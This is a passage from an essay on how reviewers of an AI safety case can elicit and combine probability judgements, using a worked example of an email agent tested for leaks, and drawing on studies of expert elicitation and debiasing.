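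Readers may also dislike being given both framings. The European Food Safety Authority used focus groups to test statements about uncertainty, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that no group had a majority that preferred statements with both framings. However, the groups were small and discussed alternative framings of only one statement. A preference for shorter sentences is also a weak reason to leave a figure out of a safety case, because its readers have to read it as part of their job.

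The more likely problem is that a balanced sentence makes a count look more objective than it is, because both halves of the sentence depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the testers had excused one borderline reply, and a stricter rule would include it and make the count 2 in 300. Under that rule, the chance that the claim is true would fall to 40% for Daniel, 58% for Helen and 76% for Ruth. The scoring rule therefore belongs next to the counts.

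### Showing the conclusion under several priors

Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, measured how much conclusions depend on whose prior an analyst uses. They interviewed six academics from three fields of psychology about the size of small-to-medium effects in their field. Each expert placed virtual chips on a grid, putting more on the sizes they found more plausible, and could then adjust the curve that the software fitted to the chips. The researchers applied the resulting six priors and standard default priors to 1,710 published statistical tests.

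For each test and prior, the researchers calculated how many times more likely the data were if there was an effect than if there was none. With most pairs of priors, the data favoured the same side in over 90% of tests, and the lowest agreement was 77.5%. Agreement was lower on whether the evidence was strong, which they defined as a ratio of at least about 10 to 1 either way, and fell to 47% for some pairs. No two priors gave strong evidence for opposite conclusions in the same test.

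This is only partly reassuring for safety reviews. Daniel, Helen and Ruth also agree on the direction, since all three think the claim is more likely true than false. But the company asked for 90% confidence, so its decision depends on strength, and the psychologists' priors agreed less on that. Stefan and colleagues also told the psychologists to assume that an effect existed and was positive. Safety reviewers aren't given a shared assumption like this, so their priors may differ more.

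The calculation takes seconds once the priors exist, but the decision maker then has to work out what to do with three answers. One way to make them usable is to calculate how pessimistic a prior must be to change the verdict. Suppose the company needed only 75% confidence and each prior counted for 20 trials, as Daniel's does. The claim would reach 75% if the reviewer had expected a failure rate of up to about 7%. Daniel expected 10%, so he and Ruth could argue about whether 7% is too optimistic for email agents, which is a narrower question than whether this agent is safe.

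A developer can also choose the range of priors. If the safety case showed results for Beta(1, 99), Beta(1, 199) and Beta(1, 299), the claim would have a 91%, 96% or 98% chance of being true. The conclusion would look robust, but all three priors assume an average failure rate of 1% or less before any tests. Reviewers who saw that range first might anchor on it and treat Daniel's 62% as eccentric. They can reduce this risk by choosing the priors themselves before they open the developer's analysis, and by including the least favourable one that any of them would defend.

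### Collecting estimates before the discussion

If Ruth speaks first and says 91%, Daniel may raise his estimate from 62% without having learned anything about the agent. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to prevent this. Each person makes a private estimate, sees everyone's estimates, discusses the reasons and then makes a second private estimate. The organisers average the final estimates, so nobody has to agree.

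In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people with varied expertise into eight groups and later compared the estimates with what happened. The typical individual had an error score of 0.042 in the first round, while the typical group average had a score of 0.032. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise usefully predicted accuracy, so picking the most senior reviewer would not have been a good substitute for averaging.

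Discussion helped people find misunderstandings. One participant had estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute tow at one reef, and corrected this to 0.6 after rechecking the data. The true figure was 0.14. The researchers report that the second round further improved the judgements of individuals and groups.

Averaging did not correct overconfidence in the first round. People gave ranges meant to contain the true answer 80% of the time, but the ranges of both individuals and groups typically did so only 69% of the time. The exercise took about five weeks, with a facilitator collating comments every day for part of it, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out before the second round. A review with three people would be much quicker, but it would average out errors across fewer people.

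Researchers have used the protocol on tasks closer to safety reviews. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* applied it to judging whether published findings would hold up if somebody repeated the study. As one guard against overconfidence, participants gave lower and upper bounds as well as a best estimate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* argues that journals should review papers in a similar way. Journal reviewers, like safety reviewers, judge long arguments written by others. However, the proposal rests on its authors' experience in other settings, and it is unknown whether the protocol would produce better verdicts on safety cases.

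Reviewers also have to decide what to average. Averaging Daniel, Helen and Ruth's updated probabilities of 62%, 80% and 91% gives 78%. The bronchiolitis researchers averaged their experts' priors, giving each the same weight. If the three reviewers did this and then updated the combined prior, the claim would have an 89.8% chance of being true, almost enough for the company. The result is higher because updating gives more weight to priors under which the record was more likely. Exactly one failure in 300 had a 19% chance under Ruth's prior, compared with 0.6% under Daniel's and 0.3% under Helen's, so Ruth's prior ends up with 95% of the weight. Either method is defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the answers lets the answers influence the choice, which is the problem the group was trying to avoid.

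An average can also hide the estimate of the one reviewer who has noticed a real defect, so the report should show each reviewer's estimate and reasons alongside the average.

### Asking how the case could be wrong

Psychologists call this technique "consider the opposite". *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested it on people rating a supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance, which is much like reading a good test record. The instruction lowered their average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but did not significantly change their rating for service. The effects on cost and reuse were modest (d was about 0.3) and met the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test.

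It isn't clear that such changes reflect better reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations for why the technique works. People may settle between their original view and the opposite one, or thinking of alternatives may make them feel less certain and so choose a middling answer. Either process would correct an overconfident reviewer, but it would also pull a rightly confident one towards the middle.

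Reasons are more useful when reviewers can put them into the calculation. Suppose Helen suggests that the program checking the replies might miss half of all leaks. If she is right, the agent meets its target only if the rate of detected leaks is below 0.5%, which lowers its chance of meeting the target from 80% to 44%. This doubt matters more than the choice between Helen's prior and Daniel's. The testers can also investigate it, for example by planting leaks in some replies and counting how many the program finds.

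The request takes each reviewer perhaps an hour. Reviewers can easily end up listing objections they have already dismissed, or copying them from the developer's own section on limitations. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares two versions of the technique, one in which people write at least three arguments for the opposite view and one in which they read three supplied by someone else. In a safety review, the developer would naturally supply the arguments, so it seems wiser to have reviewers write their own before they read anyone else's. The DeepMind reviewers went further and wrote whole counter-cases.

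### Testing whether the decision maker understands the case

All of these measures depend on the final decision maker understanding what the reviewers report. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a polished safety case may no longer show that anybody understands it, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write convincing documents. They propose that the decision maker write a personal statement of what they understand, what they are taking on trust, and what they don't understand. The statement would also record whether the decision depends on each gap.

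They tried this on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. Four team members each drew up tests for one thing the decision maker has to understand: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, or the choice of that decision over the alternatives.

The last of these is what the paper calls frame selection. A "frame" here is the question the company is trying to answer, so changing it means more than rewording. In the tests, the decision maker has to say how the decision would differ under a broader or narrower frame, and describe a less suitable one. In the trial, the team itself stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and asked instead whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. The email agent's reviewers could similarly ask whether it should draft replies for staff to approve. A leak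 rate of 1% might then be tolerable, because a person would have a chance to catch each leak.

Another test is for the decision maker to imagine that it is six months later and the decision has proved unsafe, and then to explain what they misjudged. This resembles considering the opposite, except that the person assumes the failure happened and only has to explain it.

Some of the tests have checkable answers. In one, an expert plants errors in an analysis and sees whether the decision maker finds them. In another, the expert changes one fact, and the decision maker writes down a prediction of the consequences before seeing the answer. For the email agent, the expert could ask how a second leak in the 300 tests would change Helen's 80%. Someone who answered "hardly at all" would have misunderstood how little evidence there is, since the figure would fall to 58%.

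Barrett and colleagues wrote these tests but have not yet tried taking them, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions. The decision maker would mark some of the answers, and the project group would mark others by consensus, which is a weak check if the whole group shares a mistake. A team of four, with support, spent 12 weeks on the work, which covered much more than the tests.

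Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves. One wrote that they did not understand at all how the team had arrived at the probability of 1 in 10,000 in its main claim, and that the decision depended on that figure. Another was uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and wrote that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

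### Do explicit priors give false precision?

Some reviewers will object that Beta(2, 18) is just a guess in mathematical form. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) gives this objection some support. It says it may never be possible to establish how accurately a prior reflects an expert's beliefs, and that errors matter most when there are few data. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) adds that experts have cognitive and motivational biases.

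In the email agent example, if Daniel had remembered 1 failure in 20 trials instead of 2, his confidence in the claim would be 83% instead of 62%. Few people could be sure months later whether there had been one failure or two.

But Daniel's verdict depends on that memory whether or not he writes it down. Stating his prior lets readers see that a single remembered failure accounts for 21 percentage points, and ask him to look it up. They couldn't do either if he reported only that the evidence is "moderate". Printing "61.9%" without the other answers would be falsely precise, so the review should round its figures and give the range, here from about 60% to about 90%.

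A reviewer who can't defend a whole prior can state only part of one and calculate the worst case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) does this for self-driving vehicles. However, Salako and Muhammad found that when there are a few failures on record, this method takes roughly ten times as many tests as using a beta prior.

The estimates range from 60% to 90%, so the company's requirement is met only if the others accept Ruth's prior. If they don't, she can look for better evidence about the earlier software, or the company can run 212 more tests, which would bring Daniel to 90% if all were clean. Daniel puts the chance of that at 22%, and Ruth puts it at 43%. One more leak would leave Daniel at 78%, so before testing starts, the company should decide how many tests it will pay for and what it will do if another reply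 leaks.
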